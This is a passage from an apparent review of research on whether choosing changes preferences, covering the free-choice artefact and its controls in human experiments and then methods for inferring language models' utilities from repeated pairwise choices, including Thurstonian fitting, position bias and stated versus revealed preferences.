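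| Chose the print ranked 9th | 4.18 (11) | 2.00 (12) |

In Study 1, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places among people who had not yet chosen between them. This spread was reliably above zero and four fifths as large as the spread among people who had already chosen. The control participants could not have been justifying their choice in advance, since they did not know which prints they would have to choose between. Those who later chose the 9th print had already moved it up relative to the 7th. This counts against another explanation Chen and Risen consider, that ranking one print above another itself creates dissonance, which people reduce by moving the two further apart. That would have raised the 7th print and lowered the 9th for everybody.

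The older analysis would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. It would have dropped the 12 people in the main group who chose the 9th print. Among the remaining 28, the 7th print gained 1.36 places on the 9th. In the full control group of 40, the 7th print lost 0.10 places on the 9th, because the 11 people who later chose the 9th were still included. This difference is statistically significant (p = .046), and a psychologist would have reported it as an effect of choosing. When all 40 people in the main group are included, the 7th print lost 0.30 places, slightly more than in the control group.

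With the correct comparison, the two groups differed by 0.45 places, which chance could easily produce. But the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 places, so the study was too small to rule out even an effect as large as the artefact.

Chen and Risen designed Study 2 to make dissonance more likely. In Study 1, a student who made twelve choices had only an 8 percent chance of receiving any particular chosen print, which might have left little to justify. In Study 2, the students knew they would receive the print they chose, though Chen and Risen could not stock all fifteen prints and offered an extra $2 to anyone willing to go without one. The spread was a full place larger in the main group than in the control, with p = .06, which narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for significance.

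Chen and Risen call this marginal support for a real effect. The figures give a further reason for caution. If the guaranteed poster had strengthened dissonance, the spread after choosing should have risen between the studies, but it fell slightly, from 2.20 to 1.94. The difference between the groups grew because the control's spread fell from 1.75 to 0.94. The shorter procedure may have reduced the artefact in both groups and so exposed a real effect, or the control figure may have been low by chance.

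### Were people's rankings really noisy?

Chen and Risen used Study 1 to test the three assumptions behind their argument. To see whether rankings follow preferences, they compared the two rankings that each control participant gave. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Choices also followed preferences to some extent, since 57 of the 80 participants chose the print they had first ranked higher. No control participant gave the same ranking twice, so the rankings were imperfect.

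The rankings could also have changed because people's tastes changed. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Chen and Risen checked whether the first ranking still helped to predict the choice once the second was known. If tastes had changed and rankings measured them perfectly, the first ranking should add nothing. They report that it did help. Of the 36 control participants whose choice matched their second ranking, 28 chose the print they had ranked 7th the first time, compared with one of the four whose choice did not match.

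These figures don't support that conclusion. Everyone had ranked the 7th print above the 9th the first time, so if that ranking still mattered, it should have drawn people back towards the 7th. Of the nine people who ranked the 9th print higher the second time, one chose the 7th (11 percent). Of the 31 who still ranked the 7th higher, three chose the 9th (10 percent). People therefore chose against their second ranking about equally often in both directions.

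The criticism of the older experiments still holds, because a choice cannot cause a change of taste that came before it. But how well the control works depends partly on whether the variation comes from noise or from changing tastes.

### When the control itself misleads

The subtraction is exact only if choices reveal participants' preferences equally well in both orders. If control participants were tired by the time they chose, and the noise in their choices doubled, their false spread in the normal model would fall from 0.67 to 0.41. The subtraction would then show a choice effect of 0.26 that did not exist.

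Izuma and Murayama raise this objection to an experiment that Sharot, Fleming and colleagues published in 2012, which tested whether the effect of choosing lasts. The participants made the ordinary choices on the first day and the control choices three years later, after rating the options again. Nobody knows whether people's choices are equally noisy after three years. Tastes may also have changed in that time. If so, the control choices would match the last ratings better than the ordinary choices did simply because they were made right after those ratings, so the control would overstate the artefact and could hide a lasting effect.

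The control also fails if giving the second rating changes the choice that follows. Someone who has just rated the lamp above the radio may take the lamp to be consistent. In the extreme case, every control participant would choose the option they had just rated higher. The control's spread in the normal model would then be 1.51 instead of 0.67, and subtracting it would hide a real effect of up to 0.84.

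Chen and Risen looked for such differences in Study 1. In the main group, 12 people contradicted their first ranking when they chose and five contradicted their second. In the control group, the numbers were 11 and four. In each group, nine people swapped the two prints between rankings, and eight of the nine chose the print they had placed higher the second time. These figures are reassuring, but each group had only 40 people, so a moderate difference in noise could easily go unnoticed. Chen and Risen acknowledge that a proper test would compare how well each ranking predicts the choice in the two orders, which requires a more detailed model of choosing.

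Even a short delay can matter if tastes drift. Suppose that in the normal model the true gap between two equally rated options changes at random between stages, with a variance of 1 each time. The expected spread is then 0.97 in the ordinary order and 0.88 in the control, even though choosing has no effect. The control's spread is smaller because the drift between the second rating and the choice acts like extra choice noise, whereas in the ordinary order the drift after the choice affects the second rating and averages out.

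If choosing makes people think harder and so rank more accurately afterwards, only the main group has this advantage at the second ranking. In Selinger and Tapp's simulations with moderate noise, the advantage created a false difference of just 0.01 places between the groups. In their extreme case, where the first ranking was random and the second perfect, the control removed none of the false spread.

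People in the main group may remember what they chose and arrange their second ranking to fit. The control does not remove this effect, and it shouldn't if the question is whether having chosen changes later rankings. But a positive result then can't show that dissonance was the cause.

The control also makes the estimate less precise. Selinger and Tapp point out that splitting a fixed number of participants into two groups and subtracting one average from the other doubles the standard error. A researcher would need four times as many people to match the precision of a single group. Chen and Risen suggest having each person make some choices between the two rankings and others after the second, so that the same people serve in both conditions.

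## With the artefact removed, does choosing change what people like?

Chen and Risen's control measures the artefact so that researchers can subtract it. Other psychologists have tried to prevent the artefact by making people's choices independent of what they already liked.

### Blind choice and implicit choice

Sharot and colleagues removed the artefact by using a blind choice, in which people pressed a button before seeing either holiday destination. Ratings of the supposedly chosen destinations still rose slightly. In Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), Sharot calls the effect "much smaller than what we usually see" with ordinary choices. Izuma and Murayama point out that it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone.

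Experiments with blind choices also need a sound way to measure preferences afterwards. In 2010 Egan and colleagues had children choose between hidden objects, then measured the effect with another blind choice, which can't reflect a preference either. They gave monkeys the illusion of having chosen, then measured the effect with ten real choices. Izuma and Murayama object that if choosing changes preferences, those ten choices would have kept changing the preferences they were supposed to measure.

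*Choices and Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2012) used a different method, called implicit choice. Suppose Maria gives two items, a and b, the same rating. She then chooses between a and a third item, h, which she rated higher, and between b and a fourth item, l, which she rated lower, but never between a and b. She will probably reject a in favour of h and choose b over l. The researchers then check whether she rates b higher than a when she rates the items again.

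If either choice went the other way, they left all four items out of the analysis, which brought the artefact back. Choosing h over a is slight evidence that a person values a less than its rating suggests, and choosing b over l is evidence that she values b more. In the normal model of the earlier sections, the false spread between a and b is 0.29 points when the gaps between h and a and between b and l are 2 points, and 0.46 when they are 1 point. Izuma and Murayama noticed that the observed spread also tended to shrink as these gaps grew.

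In a better analysis of the same experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues kept all the items and labelled a as rejected and b as chosen, whatever the person had really done. These labels depend only on the first ratings, so they can't produce a false spread, and b still gained significantly on a. Some of the labels are wrong, though, so this analysis can detect a choice effect but can't show how large it is.

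### Handing people the face they rejected

Holden objected in 2013 that a blind choice is too far from ordinary decisions to count as a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) discuss this objection in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* and offer a method that avoids it. Their participants made real choices, and a card trick then reversed some of the outcomes.

Forty people, mostly students, saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces for four seconds each and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter passed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of those six, she secretly passed them the other face. People noticed 11 percent of the swaps at once and another 9 percent when they rated the two faces immediately afterwards. In a further 13 percent of cases, they said at the end that something had seemed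 odd. They didn't notice the other two thirds, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, which is unrelated to blind choice.

People then chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3 percent of the time when there had been no swap the first time and 56.6 percent of the time when there had. When they had not noticed the swap, they repeated it 43.8 percent of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people with a strong preference may be more likely to notice a swap and so be left out of it. The other two figures don't have this problem because they include every trial.

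The artefact is absent because chance decided which face each person received. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose the left face and the experimenter swaps half the cards at random. Then 50 people receive each face, and in both groups 35 had chosen the left one. The two groups have the same tastes, so a later difference between them must come from what they received and believed they had chosen. At the end of the experiment, people rated the faces one at a time on a ten-point scale. Those who had received the left face rated it 0.9 points above the right one, while those who had received the right face rated it 0.1 points above the left one.

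A second experiment tested whether people come to like a face more just from looking at it for longer. Twenty people spent ten seconds holding a photograph they knew they had rejected, and 78.3 percent of their later choices matched their first. Among 20 others, who had received the rejected photograph through a swap, 61.6 percent matched. Looking alone does not seem to explain the effect. But people in the swap group had also explained their supposed choice, and may have partly talked themselves into liking the face. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of explaining the choice from that of the supposed choice itself.

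They favour Bem's self-perception theory over dissonance. In related work, people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they missed one, so the missed swaps showed no sign of the tension that dissonance theory requires. After a swap, ratings of the face that people wrongly believed they had chosen rose more than ratings of the other face fell. In the blind-choice experiment, ratings of the chosen destinations rose, while ratings of the rejected ones did not fall. Believing that they chose something apparently affects people's ratings more than believing that they rejected something.

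It is less clear how long the change lasts. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) repeated the face swaps in Singapore and found no difference in ratings two weeks later. The three-year study by Sharot, Fleming and colleagues suggests that the change does last, but Izuma and Murayama note that it reports a significant difference from the control only on the first day, not after three years.

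### The pooled results

Psychologists usually compare such experiments using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected experiments: the two by Chen and Risen, the blind-choice experiment, and a brain-imaging study by Izuma and colleagues that used the rate-rate-choose control. The pooled effect was d = 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies by Kenworthy and colleagues gave 0.61, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.66.

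Izuma and Murayama had only four experiments, and to calculate the effect for one of them they had to use a correlation from another. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies designed to exclude the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total, and obtained d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that psychologists had left unfavourable results unpublished.

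If spread follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a d of 0.40 means that a person who has chosen will show more spread than a person in the control group 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect and 67 percent for the older d of 0.61. The two corrected estimates are consistent with each other because their intervals overlap, and both intervals exclude zero. The larger estimate, 0.40, is about two thirds of the older one. The artefact may not account for exactly the other third, because the studies used different objects and procedures. The corrections also varied, and any that left part of the artefact in place would have raised the average.

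Johansson and colleagues compare Izuma and Murayama's pooled effect size of 0.26 with 0.73 for their own final ratings. This comparison makes the card trick's effect look larger than it should, because their calculation treats 240 choices by 40 people as 240 separate observations and divides by the variation between choices, whereas most of the pooled studies use the variation between people.

An average effect also reveals little about individuals. Using data from the brain-imaging study, Izuma and Murayama estimate that uncorrected spread explains only about 28 percent of the variation between people in how much their preferences really changed. A researcher who uses uncorrected spread to identify the people who justify their choices most is therefore measuring mostly noise.

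### A test with real money

Economists have reasons to distrust this evidence even without the artefact, because participants mostly rated things they would never receive and several of the best methods depended on deceiving them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided both problems in an experiment with paid lotteries. They submitted the plan to a journal and committed to a test before collecting any data.

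They fixed people's choices by making one option plainly better. A lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then take it, whatever they think about risk. One set of lotteries looked like this:

| Lottery | Chance of the larger prize | Larger prize | Smaller prize |
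|---|---|---|---|
| a, the target | 32% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| c, for people meant to choose a | 27% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| c, for people meant to reject a | 37% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| b, the later alternative | 38% | £3.70 | £1.70 |

Each person first chose between a and a randomly assigned version of c, which was either worse or better than a. They then chose freely between a and b, neither of which dominates the other. If choosing a makes people like it more, those who took it over the worse c should prefer it to b more often than those who gave it up for the better c. The first choice can't produce the artefact because nearly everyone picks the better lottery, whether or not they like a more than b.

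(In some versions c was also worse than b, or better than both lotteries. Alós-Ferrer and Granic included these because a poor option can make a similar but better one look attractive merely by contrast. It made no difference to the results.)

Alós-Ferrer and Granic recruited 840 people in Britain through an online platform. Each person made eight choices of the first kind, then eight of the second, and played one of the sixteen chosen lotteries for real money. A separate group of 120 people had not seen the target lotteries before the second stage. Of the 718 usable participants in the two main groups, 132 took a dominated lottery at least once and were excluded, as planned, leaving 586.

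On average, people who had chosen the target lotteries picked them again in 6.05 of the eight later choices. Those who had rejected them picked them in 6.02, and the separate group in 6.06. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.37), even when Alós-Ferrer and Granic included the people they had excluded. In their simplest regression, the difference was 0.4 percentage points per choice, with a standard error of 1.7, so an average effect of more than about four points is unlikely.

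In four of the eight later choices, however, between 86 and 98 percent of people preferred the target anyway, which left little room for an increase. In the four harder pairs, the target's share averaged about 60 percent among people who had chosen it and 58 percent among those who had rejected it. In the regression, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger in the harder pairs than in the easier ones, but the standard error was also 2.7 points. A modest effect on close choices is therefore still possible.

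People also had nothing to justify in their first choices. Someone who turns down a 27 percent chance of £4.70 for a 32 percent chance of the same prize gives up no advantage, so dissonance theory predicts no change. Self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour as an onlooker would, hardly predicts one either, since an onlooker would learn only that the person likes money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices with a real trade-off might behave differently. Their result is still strong evidence against the broader claim that merely picking something makes people like it more, even when the choice is uninformative.

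### Thinking before choosing

In an ordinary free-choice experiment, people compare two options they had previously rated separately, and the comparison may change their opinions before they choose. Lee and Holyoak (2024) point out that most studies can't detect this, because they measure preferences only before and after the choice.

Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of a person choosing between a chocolate bar and an orange. She first rates both highly, thinking mainly about taste. When she has to choose, taste doesn't decide it, so she also considers health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates the two again, so she now rates the orange higher. Her ratings can therefore move apart without her justifying the decision afterwards.

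Lee and Pezzulo tested this idea with models of how people decide. In the basic version, a person collects noisy evidence about both options and keeps a running total of the difference. She chooses when the total passes a threshold in either direction. A second version adds up evidence about pleasure and nutrition separately, and a third lets one of the two start before the other. The model's spread is the gap in value that the evidence implies at the moment of choice, minus the gap in the first ratings.

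The models were fitted to the choices of 457 people who had rated snacks, chosen between pairs and rated them again. All three versions produced more spread after hard choices than after easy ones. This is weak support, because even the basic version, which relies only on noise, produces the pattern. Pairs in which one snack was tastier and the other healthier were more informative. People's ratings moved further apart after these choices, and only the two versions with separate evidence about pleasure and nutrition reproduced that.

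People's average spread after hard choices was 0.08, well below the 0.23 to 0.31 that the models produced. The median gap between two snacks was 0.21 on the same scale. The models also don't explain how people rate a snack on its own, so Lee and Pezzulo have to assume that the second ratings resemble the values a person had reached when choosing.

They argue against a purely statistical explanation using their earlier analysis of several data sets, which compared spread calculated forwards in time with spread calculated backwards. If preferences are fixed and the noise is the same each time, the first and second ratings are interchangeable and should be equally informative about the choice. The later ratings were more informative. Noise alone can't explain that, provided the comparison allows for how the experimenter picked the pairs, since ratings that were equal by design can't predict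 anything. But the asymmetry doesn't prove that tastes changed, because it would also appear if thinking about the options helped people to report fixed tastes more accurately, as in Selinger and Tapp's example.

If Lee and Pezzulo are right, the rate-rate-choose control measures more than the effect of having chosen. Only the main group compares the two options before the second rating, so subtracting the control group's result doesn't remove the effect of that comparison. Their account could also help explain why blind choices had a small effect and dominated lotteries had no detectable effect, since neither gives people a reason to reconsider what they want.

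### When one choice affects the next

Most of these experiments examine one choice at a time, but researchers often infer preferences from long series of choices. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in preference within such a series. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs, with each snack appearing seven times.

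People took the snack they had valued more highly only 64 percent of the time. Some pairs appeared twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. This suggests that their preferences changed during the session, since fixed preferences with independent noise would give the same consistency however far apart the two occasions were.

To measure the movement, Zylberberg and colleagues started from the stated prices. After every choice, they raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowered that of the rejected snack by the same amount. The amount that best explained each person's choices averaged 18 cents. At that rate, a snack that someone picked every time would be worth $1.08 more by its seventh appearance, over a third of the scale. When they let the two amounts differ, the chosen snack usually gained more than the rejected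 one lost, much as in the experiments with destinations and faces.

The free-choice artefact could produce a similar result. If the stated prices were inaccurate, adjusting them after each choice would bring them closer to people's true, fixed values and improve the predictions. Zylberberg and colleagues tested this by running the same procedure from the last choice to the first. If values were fixed, the order shouldn't matter, but the procedure explained the choices better in the true order. The result held in a second data set but not in a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

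The test rules out fixed values in the first two data sets, but it doesn't show that choosing caused the change. Zylberberg and colleagues built another model in which a snack's value drifts while a person thinks about it, then continues from where it left off when the snack next appears. Choosing has no effect on value in this model, but the simulated choices produced similar adjustments and the same difference between the two directions. For example, someone who craves salt for ten minutes will repeatedly choose salty snacks, and each choice will predict the next without causing it.

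The two explanations have different consequences for anyone who uses the choices to measure preferences. If cravings come and go, a single value fitted to the whole series is an average over passing moods. If choosing itself changes the values, the measurement can create a preference. Suppose Maria likes two snacks equally and takes the first by chance. If its value to her rises by 18 cents and the other's falls by 18 cents, the first is now worth 36 cents more to her than the second. If that gives it a 60 percent chance of being chosen next time, and she does choose it, the gap grows to 72 cents and the chance rises to about 69 percent. A researcher looking only at the finished series might report a clear preference that began with a chance choice. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to assign some of the early choices at random and see whether later choices favoured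 the assigned snacks.

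## How are an AI model's values inferred from pairwise choices?

In the snack experiment, one choice could affect the next because the same person made all 210 of them. Researchers studying a language model can avoid this by asking each question in a fresh context. Mazeika and colleagues collected many thousands of separate answers to "A or B?" and searched for the utilities that best explained them. Some later studies copy their procedure, and others test how much the resulting utilities reveal about a model.

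### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tell the model that two options describe observations about the state of the world. They then ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and list the options as A and B. They put each pair to the model 20 times, ten times in each order, usually at temperature 1. If the model picks a horse over a kayak in 14 of the 20 answers, they record a 70 percent preference for the horse.

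Asking about all 124,750 pairs 20 times each would take nearly 2.5 million questions, so the researchers ask about only 2N log₂N pairs, where N is the number of events. For 500 events, that is just under 9,000 pairs, or 7 percent of the total. They begin with random pairs, arranged so that every event appears equally often, and fit a first set of utilities. From the remaining pairs, they then choose a batch whose events have similar fitted utilities and have had few comparisons so far. They ask about these, fit the utilities again and repeat. Most of the later questions therefore concern events the model values about equally, rather than pairs with an obvious answer, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike. For the same number of questions, this method gives more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

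Unlike Brehm's students, the models never rate anything. Their utilities are fitted to their choices, and a pair is "close" when its two options have similar fitted utilities. The models also don't see their earlier answers. Mazeika and colleagues don't say that each question opens a new conversation, but they call the preferences "independently-sampled", and each prompt contains only one question. In one test they placed the question after a long record of software work, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. That record didn't include the models' own earlier choices, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the questions shared a context.

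To turn the percentages into utilities, they use a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that an option's value varies a little each time the question comes up, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The option with the higher value at that moment wins. The difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve, so the probability of choosing x over y is

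P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is the option's fitted utility. The normal model in the earlier sections uses the same choice rule but gives every option the same amount of noise.

For example, suppose a model compares a horse, a kayak and $10, and every option has a variance of one half, which makes the square root equal to 1. The model takes the horse over the kayak in 70 percent of its answers. Since Φ(0.52) is 0.70, the horse's utility should be 0.52 higher. The model takes the kayak over the $10 in 80 percent of its answers, which implies a gap of 0.84. The horse should then be 1.37 above the $10, and the model should take it over the money 91 percent of the time. If the model does so only 85 percent of the time, no three utilities match all three percentages, so the researcher finds the utilities that make the observed answers most likely. These are 0.53 for the horse,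 0.10 for the kayak and −0.63 for the $10.

| Pair | Answers out of 20 | Observed | Gap implied by this pair alone | Predicted by the fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 14 | 70% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Kayak over $10 | 16 | 80% | 0.84 | 77% |
| Horse over $10 | 17 | 85% | 1.04 | 88% |

Only the differences between utilities are meaningful. Adding 5 to all three utilities wouldn't change any prediction, so a negative utility for receiving $10 doesn't mean that the model dislikes it.

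Mazeika and colleagues also let σ differ between options. In this example, giving the kayak a smaller σ than the other two would reproduce all three percentages exactly, so three options are a weak test of the method. With 500 events, the method has to fit nearly 9,000 percentages using only about 1,000 numbers.

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utilities of different numbers of lives. They then calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. Because the curve is logarithmic, these ratios are sensitive to small errors in the utilities. If a is 0.3 for both countries, a utility difference of 0.69 gives a ratio of ten to one, and an error of 0.1 in that difference would change the ratio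 to about seven or fourteen.

An option can also mean different things to different models. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which believed cancer had already been cured might attach little value to news of a cure.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

Mazeika and colleagues test the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fit. A prediction is correct when the option with the higher utility is also the one the model chose more often. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with 50.3 percent for utilities fitted to random answers. Accuracy was generally higher for more capable models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

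This shows that the choices aren't random, but accuracy measures only which option the model prefers in each pair. If the utilities predict that the model will choose an option 95 percent of the time and it does so 55 percent of the time, the prediction still counts as correct. The trade-offs between lives depend on the size of the gaps between utilities, which this test doesn't check.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the procedure to GPT-5.1. He wrote 144 short teaching scenarios and put each of the 10,296 possible pairs to the model ten times, five in each order, in separate requests. Of the triples he sampled, 99.78 percent were free of cycles, and the fitted utilities matched the direction of 92.79 percent of the preferences. A third of the scenarios followed an educational principle, a third were neutral and a third violated one. Two thirds of the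 pairs therefore compared scenarios of different kinds, which made some of the consistency easy to achieve. Autenrieth also compared the model's choices with ratings from 23 human experts on a nine-point scale. He did not collect ratings from the model, so the study can't show whether the model's choices agree with its own ratings.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions without fixed options, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities therefore predict open-ended answers as well as choices between A and B, though these answers are still statements about preferences, not actions.

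### How noisy are the choices?

Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its choice noise directly. Mazeika and colleagues report that the option GPT-4o chose more often received 90.3 percent of the answers on average. For random answers the figure was 58.7 percent rather than 50, because one option usually leads by chance after 20 answers. At GPT-4o's level of noise, two answers to the same pair, each with the options in random order, would agree at least about 82 percent of the time. GPT-4o would probably be more consistent on randomly chosen pairs, since the procedure favours pairs with closely matched options.

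Part of the noise in a model's choices comes from the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. When the options were close in value, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

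Averaging the results from both orders cancels a model's habit of choosing an option by its position. A researcher who asks in only one order will see the same option win every time and may mistake the habit for a stable preference.

Temperature had little effect on the fitted utilities. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities at different temperatures correlated at more than 0.99. The number of repetitions had more effect on GPT-4o. If a model's true preference is 50 percent, the percentage recorded from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a recorded 60 percent may be due to chance.

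Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced A and B with other labels. The utilities of both models still correlated strongly with the originals. But a correlation over the whole set depends largely on big differences in utility, such as that between an asteroid strike and a gift of $500,000. It can remain high even if the order of many close pairs reverses, and a free-choice experiment depends on close pairs.

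Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are more doubtful about surveys of models' cultural values. They tested whether the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, whether a model's position on a few issues predicts its position on others, and whether prompts can reliably make it represent a particular culture. They conclude that such surveys have serious limitations and that researchers should routinely check how robust their results are.

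### One ranking or several?

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that an AI model may instead switch between several consistent rankings. If it ranks three people differently in different answers, the pooled answers can form a cycle, just as the combined votes of consistent voters can.

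Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the more populous of two American cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The items in each pair were labelled with two random letters instead of A and B. The researchers used four versions of the instructions, which differed in wording and in whether they gave the model a role such as professional comedian. Each version presented the pair in both orders, and the model answered every resulting prompt several times. The researchers discarded any answer that did not contain one of the two letters and entered the rest in a win-count matrix, a table that records how often the model chose each item over each other item.

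The researchers' test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80 percent of the time. To find out how many violations chance would produce, the researchers ordered the items by their average share of wins. They then fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its average and its opponent's. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and compared the violations with those in the real data.

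The models' violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained significant when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each version of the instructions and each order, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it. Averaged over triples of items, the excess was typically about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the task about the people in the car's path, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

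Chawla and colleagues go too far when they say that this rules out any single ranking with random noise. Strong stochastic transitivity must hold if every option has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the noise to differ. Suppose the horse has a utility of 1.5 and a σ of 2, the kayak has a utility of 1 and a σ of 0.5, and the $10 has a utility of 0 and a σ of 0.5. The formula then gives 60 percent for the horse over the kayak, 92 percent for the kayak over the $10, and 77 percent for the horse over the $10. This single ranking violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last figure to be at least 92 percent.

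A true cycle is stronger evidence, because the Thurstonian formula always predicts that the option with the higher μ will be chosen more than half the time, so it cannot produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

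The separate rankings were estimated with a mixture model that allowed up to five. In the mixture model, each answer follows, with some noise, a ranking drawn at random according to fixed weights. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest figures are the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

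Chawla and colleagues also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Thurstone's but gives every option equal noise. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities. Since they compared the mixture with an equal-noise model, the result doesn't show that several rankings predict better than one ranking with unequal noise.

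Several rankings do not always mean several sets of values. Some models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where the question has a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the mixture found only one ranking even though violations exceeded the simulated level by nearly eight percentage points, so something other than multiple rankings must have caused them.

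### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. The terms are less clear for language models, because both kinds usually come from written answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe the forced choices in their study as stated preferences. Other researchers use "stated" for answers about general principles and "revealed" for choices in a particular situation.

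Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used 23 general questions to compare the principles a model favours in general with those it follows in specific cases. One question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the related choices, the model played Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and picked between a very attractive woman with a lower income and an average-looking woman with a higher one. Gu and colleagues estimated how often a model favoured a principle across ten phrasings of the general question, and how often it followed the same principle in the specific cases. The two shares differed by 0.371 on average for GPT-4.1 and by 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a gap of 0.37, a model that favoured a principle 90 percent of the time in general might follow it only 53 percent of the time in specific cases.

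Such a gap is more than noise, but the answers may still be consistent. A model can believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the higher income. Another general question was about sacrificing one life to save five, while one of its specific cases required sacrificing two.

Gu and colleagues sent their prompts through the companies' programming interfaces. They warn that anyone using a chat website must start a new conversation for each prompt, because earlier answers in the same conversation often bias the model towards consistency. They give this as a reason for their procedure, not as a measured result.

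The format of the answer can change the gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences as much as the choice of model does. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should take priority, using five wordings of the question. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They then ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

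When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose an option in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its stated and revealed values was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the model answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions and ignored those answers in the ranking. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Among 16 models, more capable ones showed a closer match between stated and revealed values only when neutral answers were allowed in the general questions but not in the dilemmas.

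The models often gave neutral answers, with shares ranging from 48.2 to 100 percent on the general questions. A forced choice turns each of these answers into an apparent preference. Excluding neutral answers avoids this but can leave very little data. The 16 values form 240 ordered pairs, and asking about each pair in five wordings gives 1,200 questions. If a model answers 95 percent of them neutrally, only about 60 answers remain for ranking all 16 values.

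A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, however. A model may say "it depends" because its developer trained it to be cautious about moral questions, or because the answer depends on details the question omits.

Mahajan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and argue that their rankings therefore don't reflect randomness in the answers. A temperature of 0 makes the answers repeatable, but it hides the noise without removing it.

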